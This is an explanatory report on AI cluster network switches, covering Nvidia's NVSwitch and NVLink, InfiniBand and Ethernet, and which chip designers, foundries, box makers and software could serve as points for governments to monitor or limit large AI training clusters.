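# Makers of AI network switches as a point of governance control

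## How AI network switches work and who in the supply chain could control them

A network switch takes in data on many ports and sends each piece out through the port that leads towards its destination. Companies that train large AI models use thousands of switches to connect their processors, often a hundred thousand or more, into one cluster. The forwarding happens in a *switch chip*. Only a few companies design these chips, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco. A *switch box* is the finished device that a data centre buys, which combines one or more switch chips with power, cooling, ports and software.

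Switches matter to AI governance, the field concerned with how governments and others can steer the development and use of AI, because few companies design them. Plans for governing AI hardware mostly concern processors. A hundred thousand processors are of little use for training a frontier model if they cannot exchange data, so a government that wants to know who is building a very large cluster, or to stop someone from building one, could also turn to the companies that supply the network. Its success would depend on what those companies control and when they control it.

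### Why processors exchange data

A large model does not fit in the memory of one processor, and one processor would take far too long to train it. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), needs at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 processors just to hold its parameters. The paper estimates that training the model in 60 days takes roughly 18,500, which is close to the 16,000-plus that Meta reported using.

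Engineers divide the work of training a model among many processors, and each way of dividing it creates different network traffic. In *data parallelism*, groups of processors hold copies of the same model and train on different text. After every step, they must add up their gradients, the corrections each group has calculated for the parameters, to keep the copies identical. In *tensor parallelism*, several processors split a single calculation inside the model and combine their partial results repeatedly, in every layer.

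Tensor parallelism is the more demanding of the two. In an example from Xu and colleagues, eight processors share the layers of the Llama model, and each must send about 470 megabytes to combine their results once. To finish in two milliseconds, each processor needs 235 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. A fast network card delivers 100 gigabytes per second, so this would take nearly five milliseconds over an ordinary cluster network, and the delay would recur across the model's 126 layers. Running a finished model involves smaller messages, but on plausible assumptions about response speed, each exchange has to finish in only 4 to 10 microseconds.

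Every processor in a training run also has to wait for the slowest transfer. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al.) describes the networks on which OpenAI and Microsoft train their largest models. During one run on 50,000 processors, a single faulty optical transceiver interrupted the links of three working machines for about a minute, and the whole job's throughput fell by about a quarter.

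### One exchange through two networks

Data centres meet these demands with two networks. The *scale-up network* covers short distances at very high speed, so the processors in a rack or a group of racks can work almost as one machine. The *scale-out network* joins many such groups into a cluster, usually over Ethernet or InfiniBand, a networking standard for supercomputers. Nvidia now supplies most InfiniBand switches. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a data centre in Atlanta where each rack holds up to 72 Nvidia processors on a scale-up network called NVLink, and an Ethernet network with two tiers of switches connects the racks.

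At the end of a training step, every processor in such a cluster holds a new set of gradients. The processors in each rack first add theirs together over the scale-up network, so that each ends up with the rack's total for one slice of the parameters. The racks then have to combine their totals. Each processor's network card splits its slice into packets, writes a destination on each and sends them down a cable to a lower-tier switch. The chip in that switch reads the destination, looks up the right port in a table and passes the packet to an upper-tier switch, which sends it down to the lower-tier switch serving another rack. The receiving card writes the data into its processor's memory. Once the racks have combined all their slices, each rack shares the result among its processors over its scale-up network, and the next step can begin.

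The packet has gone through three switches. If both processors had been connected to the same lower-tier switch, it would have gone through one. Araujo and colleagues found that a tiny message on one of their clusters took 6.5 microseconds by the longer route and 5.1 by the shorter.

A model's design partly determines how much the scale-out network holds it back. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains how the Chinese developer DeepSeek designed its model around a slow one. The model has 256 specialised sub-networks spread over eight servers, and it sends each token (a fragment of text) to eight of those sub-networks. NVLink inside a server had about four times the usable bandwidth of the InfiniBand links between servers. DeepSeek therefore sent a token across InfiniBand only once per server and used NVLink to carry it to the other processors there. It also restricted each token to sub-networks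 on at most four servers. Engineers would thus have some room to adapt if someone tried to limit AI by limiting networks.

### How many switches a cluster needs

The number of ports on a switch chip, its *radix*, determines how large a network can get with a given number of tiers. Take chips with k ports and build two tiers. Each lower switch gives half its ports to processors and runs one cable from each of the others to a different upper switch, so there are k/2 upper switches. Each upper switch runs one cable to every lower switch, so there are k of those. That gives:

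- processors: k × k/2 = k²/2
- switches: k + k/2 = 3k/2

The even split lets traffic leave a lower switch as fast as it arrives from the processors. An operator who can accept slower traffic between groups can buy fewer upper switches.

Adding a third tier lets the network connect many more processors. The network then consists of k blocks, each with k/2 lower and k/2 middle switches, under a top tier of k²/4 switches. It connects k³/4 processors, and *FatPaths* (2019) puts the total number of switches at 5k²/4. With 64-port chips (k = 64), two tiers can connect up to 2,048 processors and three tiers up to 65,536.

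The leading switch chips of 2026 have a total capacity of 102.4 terabits per second (Tbps). *Multi-Plane HyperX* (2026) lists several ways an operator can divide that capacity, from 64 ports of 1.6 Tbps to 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second. With 512 ports per switch, a two-layer network can have 512 lower switches that each serve 256 endpoints, or 131,072 endpoints in total, and 256 upper switches that connect the lower ones. That is 768 switches, or about one for every 171 endpoints.

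That ratio is a bit optimistic, because 200 gigabits per second is a quarter of what a current training cluster gives each processor. In The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*, Broadcom's Peter Del Vecchio explains that clusters get the rest by adding parallel copies of the network, called planes. Four planes give each processor 800 gigabits per second and need four times as many switches as one plane.

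| Network | Chip capacity | Bandwidth per processor | Processors | Switches | Processors per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tiers, one plane | 102.4 Tbps | 200 Gbps | 131,072 | 768 | 171 |
| Two tiers, four planes | 102.4 Tbps | 800 Gbps | 131,072 | 3,072 | 43 |
| Two tiers, eight planes | 51.2 Tbps | 800 Gbps | 131,072 | 6,144 | 21 |
| Three tiers, one plane | 51.2 Tbps | 800 Gbps | 65,536 | 5,120 | 13 |

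The eight-plane row shows a design by Araujo and colleagues for clusters of more than 100,000 processors. The two-tier rows need one switch for every S/(3b) processors, where S is the capacity of the switch chip and b is the bandwidth each processor gets. Dividing the chip into more, lower-bandwidth ports lets two tiers connect more processors but does not change this ratio.

Governments could count switches more easily than processors, because a cluster of 131,072 processors contains only a few thousand scale-out switches. Sales records would also give a rough idea of the largest cluster a customer could build. For example, 3,000 switches of 102.4 Tbps each can give about 128,000 processors 800 gigabits per second each at full bandwidth.

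This count is only rough. The customer could need fewer packet switches by accepting lower-bandwidth links, or avoid most of them by wiring processors directly to one another or using optical circuit switches. The count also excludes the scale-up switches inside the racks. Ordinary data centres buy the same Ethernet switches for non-AI work, so a large order for switches is weaker evidence of AI use than a large order for AI processors.

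A customer cut off from the newest chip could still build the 131,072-endpoint network with 51.2 Tbps chips. It would need three tiers and about 2,560 switches instead of 768, and The Next Platform estimates that it would use about twice as much power. The extra switches and power would be expensive, but a rich buyer could afford them.

### From chip designer to buyer

Turning a switch chip design into a working network takes five kinds of company or software, which offer opportunities for control at different times.

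The *chip designer* decides what the hardware can do, including how many ports it has, which packets it recognises and what it measures. Marvell's *Teralynx T100 Data Center Ethernet Switch Product Brief* shows on-chip engines for monitoring traffic. A government that wants hardware to block certain connections would have to start with the designer. After the sale, the designer still supplies the driver software that lets an operating system control the chip, and can change functions through an update if the customer installs it. Designers differ in how much they know about the final customer. Nvidia sells switches, not chips, as the analyst Bob Wheeler notes in Gazettabyte's *Tomahawk 6*, so it deals with whoever buys the box. Broadcom sells *merchant silicon*, chips that other companies build into their own boxes, and a chip may change hands more than once before it reaches a data centre.

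The *foundry* manufactures the chip. TSMC in Taiwan makes Broadcom's 102.4 Tbps chip, the Tomahawk 6, on its 3-nanometre process. A foundry knows who ordered the chip and how many wafers it shipped, but it may not know what the chip is for. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes how this has already made it hard for foundries to tell which export restrictions applied to a customer's AI processor design.

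The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces American export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule required foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip until somebody showed otherwise. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, an approved designer could do so by attesting to the chip's performance, and a packager outside certain countries by attesting that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A foundry can therefore serve as a checkpoint. It can also refuse future orders, but it cannot alter chips that have left the factory.

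The *box maker* builds the chip into a switch. Supermicro's *Datasheet SSE T8264* describes a 102.4 Tbps model with 64 ports, power supplies, fans, and an eight-core Intel processor with its own memory and solid-state drive, so the switch contains an ordinary small computer. The box maker installs the firmware that starts this computer and has a serial number and delivery address for every unit. It can later offer or withhold repairs and firmware updates. If the customer resells the switch, the maker may never learn of it.

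The *operating system* runs on that small computer, fills in the chip's forwarding tables and collects its measurements. Many operators use SONiC, an open-source system that began at Microsoft. It runs on chips from several makers because it communicates with the hardware through a common interface, which the SONiC Foundation describes as vendor-agnostic. *How SONiC Powers the World's Largest AI Infrastructure* (Lu and Mahajan, 2026) reports that SONiC can now receive counters for every port at millisecond intervals and export them to an outside collector. SONiC can therefore already collect much of what a regulator might want to monitor. But port counters measure the volume of traffic, not its purpose, and whoever runs the software decides where the data is sent.

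That person usually works for the buyer. Microsoft runs SONiC on commodity switches to avoid depending on one vendor. Araujo and colleagues went further and turned off the switches' own route-finding. The sender's network card writes the full path into each packet, and the switches follow tables that the operator loaded at installation. One of their clusters uses both Nvidia and Broadcom switch chips. Buyers like these can replace the operating system without anyone's permission. They also know which processors are running which job, which suppliers can't learn from sales records.

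Anyone who wants to put a rule into the network therefore faces a trade-off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that management software already has rich information about how a whole cluster fits together, but may be easy to tamper with. A switch has information only about the devices directly connected to it. The paper leaves open whether a limit on cluster size belongs in the software, the switches or the AI chips. It seems clear, though, that a limit in an open operating system lasts only as long as the buyer keeps it. A lasting limit would have to be built into the chip, or into firmware that refuses to start unapproved software.

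### What a government can ask of a maker

Under the oldest method, *licensing sales*, the maker needs a government licence before it ships certain chips or switches to certain customers or countries. The licence gives the government no control over a switch that has already arrived.

A government can *require customer records*, so that makers must find out who is buying and where the equipment will go, and keep or report that information. The small number of switches helps this lever more than any other, and box makers already hold much of the information.

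It can *require built-in limits* that prevent the hardware from connecting more than a set number of processors or carrying more than a set amount of data between groups, as the Fixed Set proposal would do for AI chips. The designer has to build in these limits years ahead.

Another option is to require monitoring functions that record what is connected or how much data passes, in a form an inspector can trust. A device outside the switch could do this recording. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a separate gateway that taps a cluster's traffic and processes it for later checking. Monitoring is also closer to practical use than hard enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks mechanisms by feasibility, and most of those it ranks as highly feasible are monitoring or administrative measures, while hardware off-switches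 still need research and development.

Finally, a competition authority can *attach conditions to a merger*, approving a takeover only if the merged company promises to sell on certain terms, as China did when Nvidia bought the InfiniBand maker Mellanox. The authority has to wait for a deal, but it can set conditions even if no switches are designed or made in its country, as long as the companies want to keep doing business there.

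## Nvidia's NVSwitch, the switch inside the rack

Nvidia designs both parts of the scale-up network in its racks. *NVLink* is the very fast link that carries data in and out of each AI processor, and *NVSwitch* is the switch chip that joins those links so that any processor in the rack can reach any other. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and server makers, many of them Taiwanese, build them into racks. Nvidia has so far been the only supplier of switches for NVLink. The scale-up network can therefore look like the easiest part of an AI cluster to govern, because a government would have to deal with just one company.

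### How the switch joins 72 processors

Nvidia's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025) gives the layout of the GB300 NVL72, a rack from the Blackwell generation of processors. The rack has 72 processors, four in each of 18 compute trays, and 18 NVSwitch chips, two in each of nine switch trays. Each processor has 18 links, one to every switch chip, and each switch chip has 72 ports, one for every processor. The rack contains 72 × 18 = 1,296 links, all copper.

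Any two processors are one switch chip apart. Each link carries 100 gigabytes per second, so a processor has 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) and the whole rack has about 130 TB/s. Nvidia counts traffic in both directions, while makers of Ethernet switches count only one. In one direction, a processor can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, nine times what an 800-gigabit network card can send. The 470 megabytes that each processor had to send in the earlier Llama example would take about half a millisecond over NVLink, instead of nearly five over the network card.

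Processors use NVLink to read and write one another's memory. Software gives each processor's memory its own range of addresses. Suppose processor 5 needs numbers that processor 60 holds. Processor 5 sends a request for the right address over one of its links. The switch chip at the other end forwards the request to processor 60, which sends the numbers back through the switch. A program on processor 5 can use processor 60's memory much as it uses local memory.

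NVSwitch can also do arithmetic, which speeds up combining partial results in tensor parallelism. Without this, processors pass partial sums among themselves and then pass the finished sum around, so each sends the data roughly twice. With NVSwitch, each processor sends its numbers once, the switch chips add them, and every processor receives the total. Nvidia therefore rates the GB300 rack at 260 TB/s for this operation, double its ordinary figure.

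A single layer of switches can serve only as many processors as each chip has ports, which is 72 here. To connect more, Nvidia has to link switches to each other. It designed Blackwell's version of NVLink for groups of up to 576 processors and plans groups of up to 1,152 for later versions. The older H100 servers held eight, and their boards had no NVLink connection to a second board, according to Nvidia's management software guide for its smaller servers (2019, since updated). Nvidia's design decisions therefore set the largest group of processors that can share NVLink.

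Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, went into full production in 2026. Its rack still has nine switch trays (Tom's Hardware, *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*). Nvidia first planned 3.6 TB/s per processor and 260 TB/s per rack but later lowered both figures, as Amir (2026) reported in October in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. The table uses Nvidia's current figures.

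| | Blackwell (GB300 NVL72) | Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 72 | 72 |
| Switch trays | 9 | 9 |
| NVLink bandwidth per processor | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack | 130 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth per processor | 0.2 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |
| NVLink compared with scale-out | 9 times | 6.7 times |

The bandwidths in the table count both directions. NVLink's bandwidth grew by about two-thirds, but that of the scale-out connection more than doubled. A buyer who had to do without NVLink would therefore lose a slightly smaller share of each processor's bandwidth than with Blackwell, though still most of it.

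### What Nvidia controls after the sale

Large cloud companies buy most of these racks. Nvidia names Microsoft, CoreWeave and Oracle as companies deploying the GB300 at scale. Governments have an interest too. In Japan, Nvidia is working on a national AI system with 27,500 Rubin processors, enough to fill about 380 racks. Server makers sell many of the racks, so they may know more about the final customer than Nvidia does. In a guide to the GB200, the rack before the GB300, Nvidia (2025) refers customers to their server maker for several supporting manuals.

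Nvidia's control over a delivered rack comes mostly from software, because NVLink cannot join the processors into one network until software has set it up. Nvidia's *subnet manager*, adapted from its InfiniBand switches, fills in the routing tables on the switch chips. Its *Fabric Manager* sets up routing on the processors, configures the links and monitors them for errors. In a GB200 rack, both programs run under NVOS, Nvidia's operating system for the switch trays, and are upgraded whenever the customer upgrades NVOS. They restart automatically when the switch does, so a rack should keep working if Nvidia stops sending updates.

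The same software can divide a rack into *partitions*, groups of processors that can exchange data over NVLink only with one another. A processor can belong to only one partition at a time. A cloud company might give 36 processors to one client and 36 to another, and neither client could reach the other's memory. The software sets the boundary by configuring the routes and addresses on the processors themselves.

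This partitioning is close to the hardware some governance proposals call for, which would let a processor communicate at high speed only with an approved group. But here the customer's own administrator chooses the group, and can create partitions, move processors between them and delete them. The software normally starts with a default partition in which all 72 processors can communicate. A factory reset of NVOS also returns the management software to its default state, so an administrator could escape a partition limit without breaking anything.

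Firmware, the low-level software inside the hardware, is harder to change. Nvidia supplies a tool for customers to check and update the firmware in their racks. Digital signatures can make firmware very hard to replace, because the device won't run any firmware without a signature that only the maker can produce. Unlike a rule in NVOS settings, a rule in signed firmware could survive a hostile administrator, provided that the device also blocked a return to older versions without the rule.

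Today's product has some counterpart to most of what a regulator might want, but the customer or Nvidia controls each one.

| Function | What exists now | What governance would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting which processors communicate | Partitions that the customer's administrator sets and changes | A limit that the administrator cannot change |
| Identifying hardware | A unique identifier for every processor, switch chip and tray, which the administrator can list | Proof that the list is genuine, and a register of owners |
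| Monitoring | Link errors and other measurements, for the customer's use | Records that the customer cannot alter and an inspector can read |
| Refusing to run | Fabric Manager stops if it finds an incompatible driver | A check for a valid licence |
| Capping bandwidth | Nvidia chooses the number of links when it designs each product | A legal limit for Nvidia to design to |

Nvidia has the most experience with the last of these. Its Fabric Manager guide covers the A800, H800 and H20, processors that Nvidia made for China under American export rules, and notes that they may have a different number of links from the standard models. Such a cap needs no cooperation from the buyer after delivery, but it limits permitted and forbidden uses alike.

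Nvidia has another source of control that requires no software, because its processors and NVSwitch connect only to each other over NVLink. A buyer who dislikes Nvidia's Ethernet switches can buy Broadcom's, but cannot plug Nvidia processors' NVLink ports into a Broadcom switch. Without NVSwitch, the buyer could connect small groups of processors directly, as Nvidia does in a four-processor Rubin product, and use the slower scale-out network for all other connections. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia's AI networking moat is real* (2026) argues that Nvidia leads because it designs processors, switches, software and racks together, and that this also makes customers dependent on it.

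### NVLink Fusion

In May 2025 Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies connect their own processors to its scale-up network. A company that designs a custom AI processor would otherwise have to develop a scale-up network or find one elsewhere.

The custom processor connects to NVLink through a *chiplet*, a small separate piece of silicon in the same package. The two communicate over UCIe, an open standard for joining pieces of silicon, so the processor's designer only has to build the UCIe side. Everything specific to NVLink is inside the chiplet. NVLink runs from there to Nvidia's switch trays, in a rack of Nvidia's design, and Nvidia's fabric software sets up the routes. Nvidia also licenses a design block for a different, chip-to-chip version of NVLink to makers of CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside the AI processors. The CPU makers build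 this block into their own silicon.

A licensee therefore gains access to NVLink without learning to make its most difficult parts. XPU.pub's *Nvidia GB300 board connects CPU and GPUs with NVLink* (2025) points out that few companies offer circuits fast enough to drive the links, and that licensees would need a complete implementation. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* says that Nvidia is not opening up NVLink or NVSwitch.

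The first adopters of NVLink Fusion were mostly companies that help others design chips. Enterprise AI World's *Several Companies Join NVIDIA NVLink Fusion to Support AI Infrastructure Partnerships* lists MediaTek, Marvell, Alchip, Astera Labs, Synopsys and Cadence. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA debuts NVLink Fusion to power custom AI infrastructure at scale* reported that Fujitsu and Qualcomm planned to connect their CPUs to Nvidia's processors. Companies with their own AI processors then joined. Nvidia says Amazon will use Fusion for Trainium4, its next in-house AI processor. In 2026, Nvidia announced that the start-up d-Matrix will use Fusion for its Raptor processors.

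With Fusion, Nvidia loses processor sales when Amazon fills a rack with its own Trainium4 processors, and Nvidia has no say in what a custom processor can do or which firmware it runs. But Amazon could have built that rack with no Nvidia parts, and now it will depend on Nvidia for the network. Buyers that follow others' lead see this as a good bargain. It extends Nvidia's control over the scale-up layer while weakening its control over processors.

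Nvidia's agreement with Marvell could eventually end its position as the only supplier of switches that work with NVLink. Nvidia invested $2 billion in Marvell in March 2026, and in return Marvell has to support the Fusion interface and supply custom processors and compatible scale-up networks. Liang's *NVLink licensing reshapes semiconductor alliance; potential Broadcom truce* notes that this does not necessarily commit Marvell to NVSwitch itself. If Marvell or another company sold a switch that worked with NVLink, a rule that applied only to NVSwitch would be easier to avoid.

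### UALink and ESUN

Nvidia's rivals and several of its largest customers are backing open alternatives, which would let a buyer combine processors and switches from different companies. *UALink*, a standard for scale-up links, is backed by companies including AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and its first specification came out in April 2025. The Next Platform's figures imply that a four-lane UALink connection carries 200 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Nine of these connections would match a Blackwell processor's NVLink bandwidth and 15 would match Rubin's, so the standard is fast enough. Getting switches has been harder. A month after the specification came out, XPU.pub described their availability as unclear, while Nvidia's equivalent was already in production.

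*ESUN*, short for Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking, began in October 2025 at the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs. It aims to adapt ordinary Ethernet to the short delays and reliable delivery that scale-up traffic needs. Nvidia was among the founders, along with AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. HPE, another member, hopes that any AI processor will be able to communicate over a common Ethernet standard. Broadcom already sells an Ethernet chip for scale-up networks, the Tomahawk Ultra.

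The two efforts overlap in Helios, AMD's 72-processor rack and the most direct rival to Nvidia's. HPE's switch tray for it, the Juniper QFX5252, carries UALink traffic over Ethernet using Broadcom chips. *204.8T of Switching Capacity Per Tray in the AMD Helios AI Rack* (2026), a first-hand account from HPE's June 2026 conference, gives the tray's capacity as 204.8 Tbps. A Rubin switch tray has about 96 Tbps when counted the same way.

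ITPro's *HPE unveils a raft of new networking products for AI workloads* (2026) described this tray in June as available within HPE's range of AI systems, but that does not show that customers were running it by late 2026. HPE had begun shipping a switch with nearly the same name, the QFX5250, as Sharma (2026) announced in *Industry First 1.6T Liquid Cooled Switch*, but that is a 102.4 Tbps switch for the scale-out network. Other suppliers were at an earlier stage. The Next Platform reported that the start-up Upscale AI, for example, had raised money to develop a scale-up switch called SkyHammer.

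### How far control over one supplier would reach

The claim that scale-up is easy to govern is largely right for buyers of Nvidia racks. Nvidia alone designs the switch, buyers can't substitute another, and Nvidia also writes the management software. NVSwitch has little use outside AI and scientific computing, so an order for it is much better evidence of a large AI system than an order for Ethernet switches.

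A government that already controls sales of Nvidia's processors gains little by also controlling NVSwitch, because the processors and switches arrive in the same rack. Blackwell racks have one NVSwitch chip for every four processors, so a cluster of 131,072 processors would contain about 32,800 of them. Counting them would add nothing to a count of the processors. Fusion racks are the exception because their processors may come from Amazon or d-Matrix, and Nvidia's sales of chiplets and switches would give a government a separate record of those processors.

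NVSwitch is also the wrong place to cap cluster size, because the scale-out network joins the racks. Smaller partitions would push more traffic onto that network, making training slower and more expensive. But DeepSeek's design around slow links shows that engineers can recover part of the loss.

Nvidia is not the only supplier, and Google is the clearest example. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs, processors it designs itself, and connects them through its own interconnect. Each TPU has direct links to its neighbours, and optical circuit switches join blocks of TPUs into larger systems, so Google doesn't need a chip like NVSwitch. Ironwood, the TPU generation of 2025, can form a single scale-up system of 9,216 processors, 128 times as many as a Rubin rack. A government would have to regulate Google directly, because a rule for Nvidia would not affect these systems. Google designs the network,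 owns it and trains models on it, so there is no sale to license and no outside seller whose records an inspector could compare with Google's.

Amazon developed its own link, NeuronLink, for earlier Trainium processors, but will use Nvidia's technology for Trainium4. This suggests that even a very rich company may prefer to buy a scale-up network if the terms are good. But Amazon also backs UALink and has engineers who have built such a network before, so it could return to its own design in a later generation if Nvidia's switches came with limits it disliked. Huawei would not have to change anything in response to such limits, because it builds its own scale-up systems in China.

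## Nvidia's InfiniBand and Spectrum switches between racks

Nvidia sells Quantum switches for InfiniBand and Spectrum switches for Ethernet, both used in the scale-out network that joins racks into a cluster. It has few rivals in InfiniBand but several strong ones in Ethernet. How much a government could achieve through Nvidia therefore depends on which standard buyers choose, and most have moved to Ethernet since 2023.

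### The Mellanox purchase

Both switch families came from Mellanox, a company founded in Israel in 1999 that made switches, network cards and cables for supercomputers and data centres. In *Letter From Jensen*, written to Nvidia's staff, chief executive Huang (2020) recalls the head of Mellanox telling him in November 2018 that several companies wanted to buy it. Nvidia made the highest bid, about $7 billion, and announced the deal in March 2019. The sale closed on 27 April 2020, days after China approved it with conditions.

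At the time, Mellanox supplied the networks in six of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. Huang wanted Mellanox because faster processors make the network the bottleneck. If a job spends 90 minutes calculating and 10 minutes moving data, processors that are ten times faster cut the calculating to 9 minutes, and the job then spends more than half its time moving data.

Nvidia kept Israel as a major engineering centre, with 2,500 employees at the time of the sale. TSMC manufactures the chips. One switch in the current Quantum-X800 generation has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second, and two tiers of these switches can connect 144²/2 = 10,368 processors. Nvidia also sells the cables and the ConnectX network cards that go into the servers. Many of these cards can run either InfiniBand or Ethernet, so a buyer who changes standard may be able to keep them.

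### How a subnet manager runs an InfiniBand network

Every InfiniBand network depends on a program called the *subnet manager*. A subnet is a group of connected devices that share one active manager. Red Hat's *Installing and configuring the OpenSM InfiniBand subnet manager* explains that a network cannot function without one, even if it consists of two machines and a single cable. Nvidia's manual for OpenSM, a widely used subnet manager, describes most of the process:

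1. The manager scans outwards from its own port until it has found every switch and network card. Each has a permanent identifier from its maker.
2. It gives each device a short local address.
3. It works out the routes. The simplest method finds the smallest number of steps from every switch to every address. If several ports offer equally short routes, the manager picks the one that it has assigned the fewest destinations so far.
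4. It writes a forwarding table into each switch.
5. It gives each port the keys for its *partitions*, the groups of ports that may communicate with one another.

The manager then scans the network again from time to time and changes the affected routes when someone adds a link or one fails.

The local addresses are 16 bits long, and the InfiniBand standard reserves a quarter of them for messages to several recipients, which leaves about 49,000 for the devices in a subnet. An operator with more devices than that has to build several subnets and join them with routers.

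To enforce partitions, a sending card puts a key in each packet, and the receiving card discards the packet if the key is invalid. The operator can have the switches check keys as well. Unlike a processor on NVLink, a port can belong to several partitions, and it can be a full or limited member of each. Limited members can exchange data with full members but not with one another. A cloud company could make its storage server a full member and its clients' machines limited members, so that every client could reach the storage but not other clients' machines.

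### Who controls the subnet manager

The customer runs the subnet manager. Nvidia's *Subnet Manager* describes a copy built into the switch, which is off until the customer enables it with a command. This copy can manage up to 2,048 nodes, but it doesn't support adaptive routing, which moves traffic away from busy paths, or SHARP, Nvidia's method of adding up numbers inside the switches.

For a larger network, the customer can run OpenSM on an ordinary server. OpenSM is open source, and two major Linux suppliers, SUSE and Red Hat, include it in their products. The customer lists the members of each partition in a text file and can change the list without restarting OpenSM.

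SUSE and Red Hat disagree about how good OpenSM is. SUSE's *Configuring a Subnet Manager* offers it as an alternative because the manager built into a switch may be outdated or have limited control over the network. Red Hat warns that OpenSM has limited features and is not actively developed, and that the built-in managers usually support newer hardware. Nvidia also distributes its own version of OpenSM with its networking software. A customer could probably keep an existing network running for years on public code, but would depend on Nvidia for new features and perhaps for support of the newest switches.

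The 2,048-node limit resembles the caps on cluster size in some governance proposals, but customers can avoid it by changing to OpenSM. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to design switches that accept forwarding tables only from a subnet manager with a valid Nvidia signature, and build the cap into that manager. InfiniBand suits this approach better than Ethernet because its switches already get their tables from a central program.

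Inspectors could use existing software to check whether an InfiniBand network has changed between visits. The subnet manager OpenSM comes with a test program that can save an inventory of every node and port on one visit and compare the network with it on the next. But the operator controls the machine that runs the test, so a dishonest operator could alter the result. The inventory also covers only one subnet, so the operator could leave out a second one.

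### How Ethernet differs

Ethernet has no equivalent program that every network must run. In a typical large data centre, each switch sends its neighbours a list of the addresses it can reach and builds its forwarding table from the lists it receives. When a link fails, the affected switches send new lists and the others adjust their tables. An operator can still centralise these decisions, as OpenAI and Microsoft did by loading fixed tables into their switches. But that design is optional, so a maker or government couldn't count on every operator having a central manager.

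Ethernet also has many more suppliers. *As Goes AI Compute, So Goes Ethernet Networking* (Prickett Morgan, 2026) names Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco as makers of modern switch chips. Switches built with any of these chips can carry standard Ethernet traffic.

Buyers can move from InfiniBand to Ethernet without rewriting much of their training software. On InfiniBand, a network card can write data directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), a standard published by the InfiniBand industry's trade association, lets Ethernet cards do the same.

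### Spectrum-X and Spectrum-6

Ordinary Ethernet can leave network capacity unused during AI training. A switch normally sends all the packets of one transfer along the same path so that they arrive in order. This works well with thousands of small transfers, because they spread across the available paths. But AI training produces a few enormous transfers, and two of them may share a path while other paths sit idle.

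Spectrum-X is Nvidia's attempt to fix this by designing Spectrum switches and its own network cards to work together. The switch sends each packet along the least busy suitable path. Packets then arrive out of order, so the receiving card puts each one in the right place in memory. The switches also send congestion measurements to the cards, which send data more slowly before queues build up.

Both functions need a capable card at each end. Spectrum switches can connect to other companies' cards, and Nvidia's cards to other companies' switches, because all of them support standard Ethernet. With a less capable card, the buyer would have to turn off packet spreading and accept slower transfers, but the cluster would still work.

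Nvidia reported in 2024 that Spectrum-X achieved 95% data throughput in xAI's Colossus, a cluster that then had 100,000 processors, and that standard Ethernet would deliver only 60%. This is a vendor's comparison with Ethernet that lacks packet spreading and congestion control, so it suggests that those functions are very valuable. It does not suggest that a buyer has to get both the switch and the card from Nvidia.

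In the networks that Araujo and colleagues describe, by contrast, the sending network cards spread the packets, and one cluster mixes switch chips from two makers. A large operator can therefore get similar benefits without an all-Nvidia network, as long as its cards can spread the packets. If more operators adopt this design, the card will become harder to replace than the switch.

Nvidia's newest Ethernet chip, Spectrum-6, has the same 102.4 Tbps capacity as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the chip as the backbone of the very large data centres that Nvidia is planning around its Rubin processors. Customers who buy the racks from Nvidia may well find it easiest to buy the network there too. Dell also sells Spectrum-6 switches under its PowerSwitch name.

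### The shift from InfiniBand to Ethernet

Ethernet accounted for more than two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in 2025, according to *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026) by the market research firm Dell'Oro Group. InfiniBand had over 80% when the firm began tracking these networks in late 2023, Converge Digest reported. insideHPC's *AI Back-End Networks Continue Shift to Ethernet* (2025) gives a figure for the period in between, and Dell'Oro's *Ethernet Extends Lead in AI Scale-Out Networks Despite Strong InfiniBand Rebound* (2026) covers the start of 2026.

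| Period | Ethernet's share of switch sales in AI clusters |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Less than 20% |
| January to September 2024 | Less than half |
| All of 2025 | More than two-thirds |
| January to March 2026 | About two-thirds |

These are shares of spending. Ethernet also leads in the number of ports, where its share is well above half and moving towards 70 to 80%, according to analysts cited by IEEE ComSoc (2026), the communications society of the engineering association IEEE.

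InfiniBand has lost share of a fast-growing market, but Nvidia is still selling more of it. In the first quarter of 2026, InfiniBand sales more than tripled from a year earlier, while Ethernet sales more than doubled. Nvidia had begun shipping faster InfiniBand switches with its Blackwell Ultra processors, and Dell'Oro thinks much of the demand came from customers upgrading existing clusters. Those customers already have InfiniBand equipment and staff who know how to run it, so they have less reason to move to Ethernet.

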